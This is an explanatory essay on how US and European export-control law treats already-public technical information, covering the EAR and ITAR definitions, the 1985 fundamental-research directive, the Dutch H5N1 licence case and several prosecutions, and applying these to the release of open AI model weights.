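# Export controls on already public technical information and their lessons for open model weights

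## How export controls came to cover knowledge

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical information to another country. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals and hostile groups. In the United States the controls cover knowledge as well as hardware, so the drawings for a missile part can need a licence just as the part does. They mostly don't cover knowledge that is already public, so nobody needs an export licence to send a physics textbook abroad.

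For about fifty years, American agencies and courts have had to decide what "already public" means, in disputes over encryption programs, weapons data, research on dangerous viruses and files for printing guns. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers can put a trained model on the internet for anyone to download. Defenders and critics of this practice both base their arguments on what people could already get without the model.

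### Licences, lists and statutes

An export licence permits a particular transaction. A State Department licence, for instance, covers only the items, uses and parties described in its paperwork, under *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* in the eCFR, the federal government's online text of its regulations.

Two bodies of regulation matter most for technical knowledge. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and technical data about them. The State Department issues them under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and lists the items on the US Munitions List. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military, terrorist or police uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export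 Control Reform Act of 2018 and keeps the Commerce Control List. Cremean (2025) describes this division in *AI Export Controls* and adds that an item missing from the Commerce list can still be controlled because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

The EAR are much older than the 2018 Act. They used to rest on the Export Administration Act of 1979, a temporary law, and when it lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The U.S. District Court (1997) in San Francisco recounted this history in a case that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought over an encryption program. Items can move between the two lists. In November 1996, during Bernstein's lawsuit, President Clinton ordered nonmilitary encryption products moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list.

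An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR". It usually is, because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from a short list of exclusions. The exporter then checks the control list, destination, recipient and intended use to see whether the shipment needs a licence, though many ordinary goods do not need one.

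BIS excludes published information and software from the EAR at the first step, along with the results of fundamental research, the content of catalogue courses at universities, and patents. This is stronger than a licence exception, because the sender of an excluded file has no duties under the EAR, whoever the recipient is. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* warns researchers that sanctions, contracts and confidentiality terms can still restrict them even when export rules do not. People have fought so hard over the word "published" because material that qualifies is outside BIS's control.

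### Technology, source code and object code

In BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. It can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a spoken explanation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

The controls mostly apply only to technology that an item "requires". BIS explains the term with a hypothetical product X, which is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E count as required technology, because they are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the threshold, even though nobody could build X without the other three. People now ask a similar question about AI models when they try to identify which ingredient takes a user past a threshold that the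 rest would not reach.

Software has its own definitions. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, in a language such as C. Another program converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. BIS treats the two forms differently inside the United States, even though they can carry out the same task. Showing source code to a foreign colleague there can count as an export, but handing over object code does not. This is probably because an engineer can learn from source code how a program works, whereas object code is closer to a finished tool. The ITAR's definition of controlled knowledge does not make this distinction. Under eCFR's *Technical data*, software directly related to a military item is technical data in any form. The definition excludes information in the public domain (the ITAR's equivalent of "published", unrelated to copyright) and general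 principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

### Exports that never leave the country

The simplest way to export knowledge is to send it abroad. An engineer in Ohio who emails controlled turbine drawings to a supplier in India has exported them, just as if the drawings had gone by ship. The State Department requires a licence to export military technical data by any means, including a conversation in person or by telephone.

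A deemed export takes place inside the United States. If an American in a California laboratory explains a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague who is a Brazilian citizen on a temporary visa, the EAR treats the explanation as an export to Brazil. It would not be an export if the colleague were a US permanent resident, or if the explanation covered only published material. Giving someone a password or decryption key that opens a controlled file needs the same authorisation as giving them the contents.

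The deemed export rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities among the usual applicants for deemed export licences, along with biochemical, medical and computer firms.

The State Department applies the idea more broadly. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release under the EAR counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while a release under the ITAR counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If someone born in Iran later became Canadian, discussing civilian technology with them would be an export to Canada, and discussing military technology would be an export to both Canada and Iran.

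These definitions are so wide that much ordinary scientific work would need a licence if the rules did not exclude public knowledge. Teaching a seminar that includes foreign students, for example, would involve repeated exports.

### From the 1977 letter to the 1985 directive

The modern form of that exclusion took shape between 1977 and 1985, starting with cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which set out the principles of public-key encryption, a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. They had worked without access to classified material, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, still regarded the technique as classified.

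The following year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work, scheduled a symposium with several more papers on the subject. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a letter warning IEEE headquarters that the presentations might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The writer, Joseph Meyer, was an IEEE member who gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium took place at Cornell University on 10 October 1977 and still featured the work of Hellman and two doctoral students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle (Stanford Center for Internet and Society).

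Meyer's letter had no official standing, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) treats it as a warning from an individual employee. But its legal argument had some basis. The ITAR covered encryption, and mailing a journal to foreign subscribers looks a lot like sending technical data abroad. If the rules applied to ideas that academics had worked out for themselves, publishing them could be an offence, and a scientist would have to ask the State Department before giving a talk.

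Cryptography was one part of a larger argument about American science and the Soviet Union. The November 1985 *Physics Today* article *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* dates that debate to the 1976 Bucy report from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson published a review usually known as the Corson report. According to the National Academies, the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific activity and weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security. The panel also recommended limiting the government's use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

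That conclusion rests on national security, not free speech. On this view, restricting research is a mistake because the country that does it falls behind. This kind of argument can support a different conclusion for another technology, or for the same technology twenty years later, if the balance of harms and benefits changes. A constitutional right to publish depends much less on such calculations. Both arguments appear in the later disputes, and people often use them together without noticing that they can support different conclusions.

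President Reagan sided with the Academy in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on 21 September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. This excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The directive covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. The products of such research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1985), and classification was to be the main means of control where security required it.

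Scientists welcomed the directive, with reservations. *Physics Today* called it a milestone but said the real test would be how it worked in practice. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* reported relief among academics but found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The qualifier "to the maximum extent possible" does leave officials some discretion. The directive is also only an instruction to agencies, so a later president can withdraw it, and it cannot amend the Arms Export Control Act. The idea has lasted mainly because agencies wrote it into their regulations, which now have separate exclusions for fundamental research and published material.

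The 1985 definition of fundamental research fits AI development badly. A company that trains a commercial model is doing industrial development, and the drafters treated publishing the results of such work as unusual. A company that releases its model publicly has a better claim under the exclusion for published material than under the one for fundamental research.

### Open weights

Mechanically, a language model is a very large formula. Its weights are the numbers in that formula, often hundreds of billions of them. The developer sets them through training, in which a computer adjusts them little by little until the formula's output matches the training material well. The finished weights are files, and the program that runs them is short by comparison and usually public. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can operate the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

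Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. This lets them watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Developers give up these powers when they publish open weights, which anyone can download and run. Users can also change their copies. A modest amount of further training, or fine-tuning, can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, lets the model run on cheaper machines. The BIS rule on foreign-made model weights also covers fine-tuned and quantized versions.

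That rule classifies model weights as 4E091. On the Commerce list, 4 stands for computers and E for technology; software would have had a D. Calling weights technology is a little odd, since they are like object code in that nobody can learn how to build anything by reading them. The classification matters because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code.

A developer cannot undo the publication of weights. Within hours of a popular release, there are copies on private disks and mirror sites in many countries, and deleting the original stops only people who have not yet downloaded it. Published books and encryption programs cannot be recalled either. Unlike a book, however, a model is a working tool, and on the day of release nobody, including the developer, fully knows what it can do. Withholding a harmless model is therefore easier to correct than publishing a dangerous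 one, because the developer can still release the harmless model later.

Much of the dispute over open weights is therefore about what is already public. Those who favour release point out that the dangerous facts are in textbooks, journals and search engines, and that comparable models are free to download, some of them from developers in countries where American law is hard to enforce. If that is right, holding back one more model protects nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool. Opponents stress how hard the public material is to use. They argue that the facts are scattered among thousands of sources, many of them wrong, and that a novice cannot tell which to trust, whereas a capable model will pick out the right ones and explain why the last attempt failed. They add that every release increases what the next developer can cite as already public.

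Both camps accept that the right comparison is with what people can already get, but they disagree about whether a fact counts as available when it exists somewhere in a library, or only when the person in question could find and use it. Export officials have faced the same question with machine tools and encryption software.

Two questions follow for anyone deciding whether a model's weights may be public. The first is how much the release would add to someone's ability to cause harm, beyond what that person could already obtain. The second is what kind of rule would hold up in court, since American judges are suspicious of any requirement to get official permission before publishing. In 1996, the judge in Bernstein's case ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful restraint on speech. When the Commerce Department took over, its regulations gave officials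 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, but the U.S. District Court found no provision for an applicant to challenge a refusal in court. A licensing rule for model weights with the same defect could be struck down even if the model were dangerous.

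## What counts as published

The EAR exclude "published" information. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (section 734.7, *Published*) covers unclassified technology or software that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". So the public must be able to get it, and the people who get it must be free to pass it on. How dangerous the information is does not affect whether it counts as published.

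The definition gives five examples, introduced by "such as", so other routes can qualify. Information is published if it appears in a subscription that any individual can buy, in a library or other public collection, or at a conference that is open to the interested public and puts no limit on distribution. Posting it on a public internet site or distributing it without limit in any other way also counts. The fifth example covers material that is not public yet. An author may send a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, organisers of open conferences or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted.

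The rest of section 734.7 makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files posted online that are ready to run on a machine that makes guns, both of which stay under the EAR even after publication. Neither exception mentions AI models, but BIS could add one that does.

The main test dates from June 2016. Under the older wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published information and software*, a publication had to be free or priced at no more than the cost of reproducing and distributing it. Under official questions and answers in the Code's 2011 edition, a consultancy that spent about $500 publishing a manual on chip factories and sold it for $15,000 needed a licence or an exception to export it. Today's text has no price test, so the same manual could count as published if anyone can buy it and pass it on. Under another answer, a doctoral thesis was publicly available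 if it was on open library shelves with a catalogue entry, but not if the university merely had a copy somewhere. These answers interpret wording that BIS has since replaced, so they are evidence of how officials have thought but do not settle what the rule means now.

### Publishing for the first time

The phrase "has been made available" suggests that information must already be public before the exclusion applies. But publishing information is often also the first export of it. When a scientist in Texas first uploads a paper to a public website, it becomes public and available to readers abroad at the same time.

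In its 2011 answers, BIS said that a scientist who wanted to publish controlled research in a foreign journal needed no licence, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Today's definition of "published" does not contain that phrase, but it lists internet posting as a way to publish. It would be strange if the first posting were an offence when it also freed everyone else to copy the file.

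The exclusion for fundamental research applies earlier, to results that nobody has yet submitted anywhere. Section 734.8, which appears next to the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* (2024), covers technology and software that arise during such research and that the researchers intend to publish. As in President Reagan's 1985 directive, fundamental research means research whose results are ordinarily published, not work for which the researchers have accepted proprietary or national security restrictions. The directive was about federally funded work, but BIS said in its 2011 answers that a company laboratory can also do fundamental research if its researchers intend to publish the results and are free to do so.

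Research can remain fundamental if a sponsor reviews the paper before publication only to protect patent rights or to make sure it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can also keep the new results secret, the research stops being fundamental. In one of the 2011 examples, a researcher at an industrial laser laboratory has to submit results to the company before publishing, and would probably need a licence to discuss them with a visiting Vietnamese colleague. Once the company clears the results for publication without restriction or delay, the researcher can discuss them freely.

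When a company tests a new AI model before deciding whether to release the weights, that review takes the research outside section 734.8, because the company might decide not to release them. The unreleased weights would be subject to the EAR during the tests, even if the company fully expected to publish them. A developer that had committed to releasing the weights whatever the tests found would have a stronger claim to fall under the section. Section 734.8 is more lenient about government review, since research that someone voluntarily submits for such review still counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the outcome.

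It is also unclear whether the fifth example in section 734.7 lets a developer send unreleased weights to outside testers. The testers may well be doing fundamental research, but the example requires that the developer intend to make the material public "if accepted for publication or presentation". That wording fits a journal or a conference much better than a company's own decision to launch a product.

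### Whether officials must approve the release

The State Department's definition of public domain reads as if it were written before the internet. CustomsMobile's *Public domain*, a copy of section 120.34 of the ITAR checked in February 2026, lists sales at newsstands and bookstores, subscriptions, second-class mail, libraries, patent offices and open conferences. According to NASA's *ITAR DEFINITIONS*, the definition also covers fundamental research at accredited American universities, and public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency". A website fits most naturally under public release, which requires that approval.

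Section 734.7 of the EAR has no such condition. In the 2011 answers, BIS considered a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance could lead to penalties under other laws, but it did not make the paper subject to the EAR.

In *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the State Department proposed replacing the closed list in its definition with a general test close to that of the EAR, which would have covered public websites. It also proposed an explicit requirement that anyone who wanted to put technical data in a book, conference talk or internet post first get approval from the department, the Pentagon's security review office or another authorised official. The department said that this requirement was "not new" and that it was only stating it more clearly.

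Under the proposal, information released without permission would remain controlled, however many people had copies. Passing it on would be a violation only if the person doing so knew the original release was unauthorised, but the government could give them that knowledge by sending a notice.

Export Law Blog mocked the drafters as people who thought the internet was just for tweets and selfies. The more serious problem is that the proposed rule is circular. Information is no longer controlled once it is public, but under the proposal no one could lawfully publish it until the government controlling it had agreed.

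The department never adopted the new definition. When the two agencies issued final rules on definitions in 2016, BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* said they covered "only a portion" of the terms that needed harmonising, and the old public-domain list was still in place in 2026. It is therefore unclear whether there is a duty to get approval before publishing, because the department had claimed that the duty already existed. A manual of military technical data that is sold in a bookshop without official approval meets the wording of section 120.34, but on the department's reading it is still controlled.

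### The Wassenaar and European wording

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items to control. Its General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Its General Software Note exempts public-domain software and software generally available to the public, such as a package sold over the counter that buyers can install themselves. The European Union copies these notes into Annex I of its dual-use regulation.

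Under the European definition, which Charatsis quotes in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, technology or software is in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", almost the same phrase as in the EAR. But the definition has nothing like the American example about manuscripts, so an author who sends an unpublished paper to a foreign editor cannot point to a rule that treats the paper as already public.

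The research exemptions differ more. The American exemption for fundamental research depends on openness, while the European exemption for basic research depends on purpose and covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A project to improve a vaccine, with every result published, could qualify in the United States but not in Europe. A secret project done out of pure curiosity could qualify in Europe but not in the United States. Charatsis quotes the European definitions from Regulation 428/2009, which the EU replaced in 2021 with a regulation that keeps both definitions.

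### The Dutch bird flu case

A Dutch dispute over a virus paper tested this wording in court. H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, wanted to find out whether it could evolve to do so easily, and the US National Institutes of Health funded the work. His team combined genetic engineering with repeated infection of ferrets, whose airways resemble ours, and produced a virus that spread between them through the air. Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the team then submitted a paper with step-by-step methods to the American journal *Science*.

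The US government handled the paper through an advisory body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, rather than export controls. In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out details that would let others repeat the experiment. Experts convened by the World Health Organization disagreed in February 2012, and in March the board changed its mind and voted 12 to 6 to publish a revised version.

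The Dutch government did use export controls. Annex I listed the virus, so sending technology for it outside the EU required a licence. According to *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), Fouchier's case was the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal. Submitting without one carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and got the licence three days later. The responsible state secretary cited the American board's favourable advice in a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

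Erasmus formally objected to the licence requirement, lost, and went to the district court in Haarlem. Fouchier's side argued that the information was already in the public domain. It said that scientists had been publishing techniques for modifying flu viruses since 2000 and had identified the mutations after the pandemics of the twentieth century, and that the team had only used this knowledge systematically. The foreign ministry replied that known methods can lead to new results, and that the journals' acceptance of the work showed it was special.

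In September 2013 the court agreed with the ministry. It reasoned that the team's choices had led to an entirely new outcome and that the paper set out which genetic changes were needed. The court also rejected the argument that this was basic research. Fouchier had described the aim as understanding how flu becomes airborne, but the judges saw making H5N1 airborne as a practical goal, and said that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. They read both exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They accepted that licensing might delay science but gave priority to security.

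The court was surely right that a new result can come from public ingredients. But its reasoning from the journal's acceptance would apply to any research paper, because journals expect new results from everyone. If novelty takes a paper out of the public domain, the public-domain exemption can never protect the first publication of research, and authors have to rely on the exemption for basic research. That exemption is also weak if judges look at the goal of each experiment, because almost every experiment has some practical goal. Fouchier's own statements weakened his claim to it. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, recalled in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had at other times described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

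Enemark makes a different objection to the claim that the information was "already out there". Publishing a paper can make methods more accessible even if each of them is already public, because collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs. Critics of open-weight models make much the same argument. Enemark adds that readers may still fail to follow a recipe correctly.

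In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam ended the case without deciding any of this. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received one with no conditions, so there was no damage to put right, and a possible effect on future cases was not enough reason to rule. The judges also annulled the district court's 2013 decision, because that court should not have heard the case. Arms Control Law reported that Dutch officials still presented the outcome as a vindication of their approach.

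So nobody knows whether the licence requirement was lawful. Van der Bruggen thought that a researcher who wanted an answer would have to be refused a licence, or go to court before applying for one. Either could delay a paper for years, so most researchers will probably just apply. The courts also didn't say what happens when a Dutch scientist publishes in a Dutch journal. This is formally not an export, but the paper can reach readers outside the EU within minutes. The question could come up often, since according to Charatsis, the European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens.

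An American author in Fouchier's position would have faced fewer obstacles, because the EAR allow authors to send unclassified manuscripts to foreign editors for publication.

### Downloads with conditions

Much of what people call public comes with conditions. The most common is copyright, which restricts further distribution because the copyright owner of a book can stop others from copying it. The European definition states that copyright does not take technology out of the public domain, and the State Department took the same view in its 2015 proposal. Section 734.7 doesn't mention copyright, but its examples include libraries and paid subscriptions, and hardly any modern library book would count as published if copyright defeated the exclusion.

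The easiest case is model weights posted on a public website under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share them. These are published under section 734.7, whether they are technology, as BIS classifies them under 4E091, or software. The ITAR are stricter, and posting weights that contained technical data about a missile would not clearly put them in the public domain unless a government agency had approved the release.

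Gated downloads are harder to classify. Some developers send the file to anyone who gives a name and an email address. This looks like a subscription open to any individual who wants it, and the file probably counts as published if recipients can share it. Other developers read each application and reject some, which makes it difficult to argue that the file is available to the public.

In one of its 2011 answers, however, BIS considered a conference open even though it admitted only leading researchers, by invitation, though any scientist in the field could apply. BIS would not have considered it open if the organisers had forbidden people to take notes. By that reasoning, how the developer chooses recipients matters less than what they may do with the weights afterwards. Stony Brook University is now more cautious, warning that invitation-only sessions may need additional review. For the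 ITAR, the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* recognises only websites "with no access controls", which would rule out even an automatic form, but this is a university's summary and has no legal force.

Weights are clearly not published if a company screens applicants and forbids them to pass the file on. This can penalise caution, because the weights stay under the EAR and the company may need licences for some recipients, while a company that gives the same weights to everyone faces neither restriction. Enemark proposed a form of restricted sharing for dangerous biology, in which a government would permit a researcher to send findings only to named recipients. At the time, EU governments could only refuse permission or allow full publication.

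Licences that limit use raise another problem, because the definition is about restrictions on dissemination. A ban on using a model to build weapons limits what people may do with it but still lets them give it to others. Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in 2023, required companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, but almost everyone else could use the model and pass it on. On the most natural reading of the definition, neither condition stops the weights from counting as published.

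That reading gets weaker when the licence makes people attach the same terms to every copy they share. They can still give the weights to anyone, but only on the developer's conditions, and section 734.7 does not say whether such a condition is a restriction. Copyright, which the exclusion tolerates, is an imperfect comparison because it applies to nearly everything people write, while a developer chooses its own licence terms. A licence that forbids sharing with people in certain countries would restrict dissemination in the ordinary sense of the words, and would probably defeat the exclusion.

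### Leaked weights and private copies

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a file-sharing link to them on the message board 4chan, and anybody could download them. Before the leak the weights were not published, because Meta decided case by case who could have them. Whether they counted as published afterwards is much less clear.

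Section 734.7 does not say who has to make the information available. If a thief's release counts as publication, Meta's leaked weights left the EAR when they appeared online. The 2011 answer about the Energy Department grant gives this reading some support, since a researcher could publish in breach of an obligation and still be outside the EAR. But that researcher was releasing their own work. A court might hesitate to let a thief remove a control by violating it, and could hold that Meta's restrictions still applied to the leaked copies.

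The State Department's 2015 proposal would have made clear that leaked military data stays controlled, and that people who pass it on are liable only if they know that nobody authorised its release. BIS's definition of "published" has no equivalent rule. This omission mattered little when LLaMA leaked in 2023, because the Commerce list had no entry for model weights then, but it would matter more if someone leaked a controlled model today.

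Whether something is legally published is a poor measure of the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge already available to a person who might cause harm. Once a stolen model leaks, someone who wants to misuse it can download it before its legal status is settled. But the thesis on the open library shelf is legally published even if nobody who might misuse it will ever find it.

The last case is a company that downloads a public model, trains it further on its own data and keeps the new weights private. The original weights remain published, but the new ones are not, because nobody has made them available to the public. Using a well-known training method does not change this. The Haarlem court reasoned in much the same way about a new virus made with known techniques, although its decision no longer stands and never applied in the United States. If the company stored only its numerical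 changes, in a small separate file, it could still send the public model abroad freely and would have to check the export rules only for that file.

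## Claims in court that the information was already public

Someone on trial for exporting controlled information can argue that it was already public. The regulatory version of this defence is that the export rules exclude public information, so sending it abroad was never an offence. The constitutional version is that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from punishing people for exporting what anyone can get, even if the rules cover it. American courts have taken the regulatory argument seriously but rejected the constitutional one. A defendant's chances therefore depend heavily on which law the prosecutors use, because some laws have no exclusion for public information.

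### The aerospace contract and the C-130 manuals

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the constitutional argument in *United States v. Edler Industries* in 1978. Edler was an American aerospace company that had agreed to give a French firm data and technical help with tape wrapping, a way of making parts by winding strips of material around a form. The State Department refused to license the exports because they went against US policy. The company carried out the contract anyway, starting while its applications were still pending. According to Judge Ely's appeal opinion, the trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he serve ten weekends in jail.

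The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read "technical data" too broadly. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) sets out the narrower reading, under which the controls covered only data "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If the data had both peaceful and military uses, the government also had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the military use. The court thought a wider rule would seriously interfere with scientific exchange.

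The court assumed that the tape-wrapping data was widely available in the United States and held that this was "not a defense recognized by the Constitution". Eleven years later, in *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey*, Judge William Norris (1989) relied on that holding against a man who sold government manuals.

George Posey ran Newport Aeronautical Sales in Costa Mesa, California. He obtained unclassified military manuals, mostly through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. Most of his customers were defence contractors who used the manuals to prepare bids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Counts Upheld in Arms Data Export Case*. In 1985 the FBI learned that he was also arranging sales to South Africa, then under apartheid. The authorities arrested him in early 1987, after catching an associate at an airport who was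 about to take manuals to South Africa via Argentina.

Posey's claim that the material was public had a different effect on each charge. One charge under the Arms Export Control Act concerned generator manuals bound for South Africa, written for the C-130, a military transport plane. A former Defense Department official testified that the department considered anything released under the Freedom of Information Act to be in the public domain. The judge told the lawyers that he had "real problems" with the charge, and the next day prosecutors asked him to dismiss it. Another charge under the Act concerned a C-130 design handbook sent to Argentina. The judge told the jury that it could not convict Posey on this charge if the handbook was in the public domain, but the jury convicted him.

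The jury also convicted Posey over the generator manuals under the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which banned sending Munitions List items to South Africa whether or not they were public. Finally, the jury convicted him of conspiracy, which required an agreement to do something illegal but not that the manuals he shipped be outside the public domain. When he lost his appeal, the Los Angeles Times' *Local News in Brief* reported that his sentence was ten years in prison, with all but four months suspended, and a $12,000 fine.

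So exporting the generator manuals could be legal under one statute and a crime under the other. Norris explained this by the laws' different purposes. The arms law was meant to keep military information from threatening national security, while the anti-apartheid law was meant to stop American resources from supporting the South African government. A law like the first can sensibly exempt public information, because a foreign government gains little from receiving information it already has. A boycott applies even if the other side could get the goods elsewhere. Prosecutors have since argued that the ITAR's exclusion for public information does not apply to China either, because China is under an American arms embargo.

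Posey also argued that the First Amendment protected him, since virtually anyone in the world could legally obtain the data. Norris replied that data harmless or even useful at home may be dangerous abroad. He argued that if the government could restrict the export only of information that was scarce at home, it would have to "purge the public libraries" of anything it wanted to keep from foreign powers, which would leave free speech worse off.

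The court's reply works well against the claim that data should be exportable because Americans can read it, but less well against Posey's actual argument that foreigners could get the manuals too. If a South African official could have requested the same manuals by post, the ban denied South Africa little more than Posey's help in finding them. The court did not examine whether an official could have done so.

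### Who has to prove it

Both arms-export charges against Posey required the material to be outside the public domain. The trial of Chi Mak shows what prosecutors have to do when a defendant claims that the material was already public. Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon, an Anaheim, California company that made electrical systems for US Navy ships and submarines. On 28 October 2005, officers arrested his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport before they could board a flight to Hong Kong. A CD in their luggage held encrypted files that Mak had supplied, including a document about the Quiet Electric Drive, a project to make submarines and warships quieter. Investigators also found a document he had written about solid-state power switches.

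The trial judge told the jurors to accept that both documents contained information required for designing, making or operating a military item, even if a witness had said otherwise. A statute bars courts from reviewing the State Department's decisions about what belongs on the Munitions List, and Mak conceded that the department's determination was not open to challenge. But the judge let the jury decide whether the information was in the public domain, and told the jurors that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it was not.

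A further instruction placed a document outside the controls if every piece of information in it was already public. So if only nine of the ten facts in an engineering report have appeared in journals, and the tenth is not public, the report is still controlled. The instruction did not cover a report whose facts are all public but whose selection and arrangement of them are new. Read literally, it would favour the defendant, though a prosecutor could argue that the arrangement is itself information.

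It is hard to prove that something has never been published. Mak's co-authors and other experts testified for him, and some said they believed the information in the Quiet Electric Drive document was public or had nothing to do with submarines. Prosecutors pointed out that the information did not appear in the most relevant patent, which was the most likely place to find it if it were public. This suggests that the information was not public but doesn't prove it, since a journal could have printed what the patent left out. The jury convicted Mak in May 2007, and the judge sentenced him to 293 months (more than 24 years) in prison.

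Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *USA v. Chi Mak*, Judge Milan Smith (2012) upheld Mak's conviction. He found that the jury instructions had placed the burden of proof correctly and that the arms export law was constitutional, partly because it excludes published scholarly work. Mak objected that the State Department did not certify the documents as technical data until eight to eleven months after his arrest. Smith answered that the certification only confirmed what the law already covered. An exporter therefore can't assume that a document is legal to export just because no official has ruled on it.

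Defendants have some further protection because the government must prove that they acted wilfully, meaning that they intended to break a legal duty they knew about. Someone who honestly but wrongly believes that a document is public has not acted wilfully. Mak wanted the judge to tell the jury this explicitly. Smith thought the general instruction on wilfulness was enough, and noted that Mak had received extensive training in export rules.

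The burden of proof helps only people who have already taken the risk of sending a document without a licence. Anyone deciding whether to send one has to judge for themselves if it is public, and may go to prison if a jury disagrees. If they ask for a licence instead, in practice the burden is on them to convince officials. Fouchier was in a similar position in the Netherlands, where his side tried and failed to persuade a court that his bird flu methods were already public.

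### Public facts and expert help

In April 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American who worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network, spoke at a blockchain conference in Pyongyang. The State Department had refused him permission to travel there. Prosecutors alleged that he and others explained how North Korea could use cryptocurrency to launder money and avoid sanctions. Americans need permission to provide services in North Korea, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions.

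Griffith said that his talk was very general and repeated what anyone could find on the internet. In January 2021 Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal district court in Manhattan, refused to dismiss the indictment in *United States v. Griffith*. Sanctions law exempts informational materials, but the indictment charged Griffith with conspiring to provide services, and a jury would have to decide whether the government had proved that charge. Griffith pleaded guilty that September, before a jury could decide, and was later sentenced to 63 months in prison. The case therefore did not settle whether a lecture made up entirely of public facts would be a crime.

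Public availability is a weaker defense when the charge is providing a service. A tax adviser provides a service even if every rule they mention is in the published tax code, because the client pays them to pick out the rules that matter, apply them to the client's situation and answer questions. If Griffith did that for North Korean officials, it would not help him much that each fact was on the internet.

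The Justice Department had made a related distinction in a 1981 memo, after the State Department asked whether a revision of the ITAR was constitutional. According to the memo, the government can require a licence when an American firm agrees to help a foreign company acquire or use military technology, because the firm's advice is part of that arrangement. The memo compares this to giving information to an accomplice in a bank robbery. But it would be presumptively unconstitutional to require a licence from someone who gives out technical data and has no connection to any foreign company, even if that person has reason to think that a foreigner might use the data to make arms.

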